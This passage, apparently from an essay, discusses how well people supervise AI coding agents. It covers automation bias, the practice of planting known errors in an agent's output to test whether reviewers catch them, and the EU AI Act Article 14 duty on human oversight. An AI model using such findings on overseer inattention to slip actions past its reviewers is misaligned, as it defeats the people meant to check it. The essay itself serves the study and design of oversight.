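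Mitchell and colleagues respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns documents for users to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions in the middle of a long task. They also doubt that better explanations will be enough, since a tired user may not read them. Both arguments are reasonable, but they don't show that people can't learn to supervise agents well.

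Proposed remedies include breaks, regular work without AI, and reviewers who don't benefit from a quick approval. Another is to plant known errors in an agent's output to see whether the user catches them, as airports test baggage screeners. Anthropic's experiment did this once per person, without telling testers what they had missed.

Planted errors might have to be frequent to keep people alert. When a hidden defect came right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, Dissanayake and colleagues' participants fixed it in 12 of 24 attempts. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so it is weak evidence that alertness fades so quickly. But an employer who planted one error a month could easily find that its effect was gone by the next day.

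### Article 14 and the duty to stay aware

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act will soon require providers of high-risk AI systems to supply them in a way that enables human overseers to understand the systems' capacities and limitations, monitor them for anomalies, and "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on their output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias.

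The requirement does not apply yet. According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), an amendment in July 2026 postponed it from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which include recruitment and education. The date for high-risk AI in products already covered by EU safety law is August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An ordinary coding assistant probably falls outside both categories, though it could fall within the first if an employer used it to screen job applicants.

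The evidence that awareness helps is mixed. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that instructions don't prevent automation bias. But when Skitka's research group trained students to recognise the bias, they made fewer commission errors, the kind a programmer makes when she approves a harmful command, though no fewer omission errors. The researchers tested the students soon after the training, so the benefit may not last through months of routine approvals. A programmer can also accept that people rely too much on machines and still not question a particular command. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study knew that passing the tests proved little, but still missed most of the hidden defects.

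Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object that the duty falls mainly on providers and neglects how design and context cause the bias. They also expect the awareness requirement to be hard to enforce. A provider can control how a request looks, but the programmer's employer decides how many agents she supervises and how soon she must deliver the code.

*Article 14* requires more than awareness, since overseers must also be able to understand and monitor the system. But these demands may be hard to meet. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that real-time oversight is difficult when agents work at superhuman speed, and that it can be costly enough to undermine the reason for using them.

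Providers could satisfy the awareness requirement with a warning screen, but users would soon learn to dismiss it. Showing each overseer which planted errors they caught and missed would be better, since feedback seems to help more than general warnings. The detailed European standard on human oversight was still in development in December 2025, when the Spanish regulator, AESIA, published its *Human oversight guideline*. Such a standard could require providers to measure how many errors overseers catch. Fifteen planted errors per person would be enough to distinguish someone who catches half of them from someone who catches one in seven, with a wrong result only about one time in 20.
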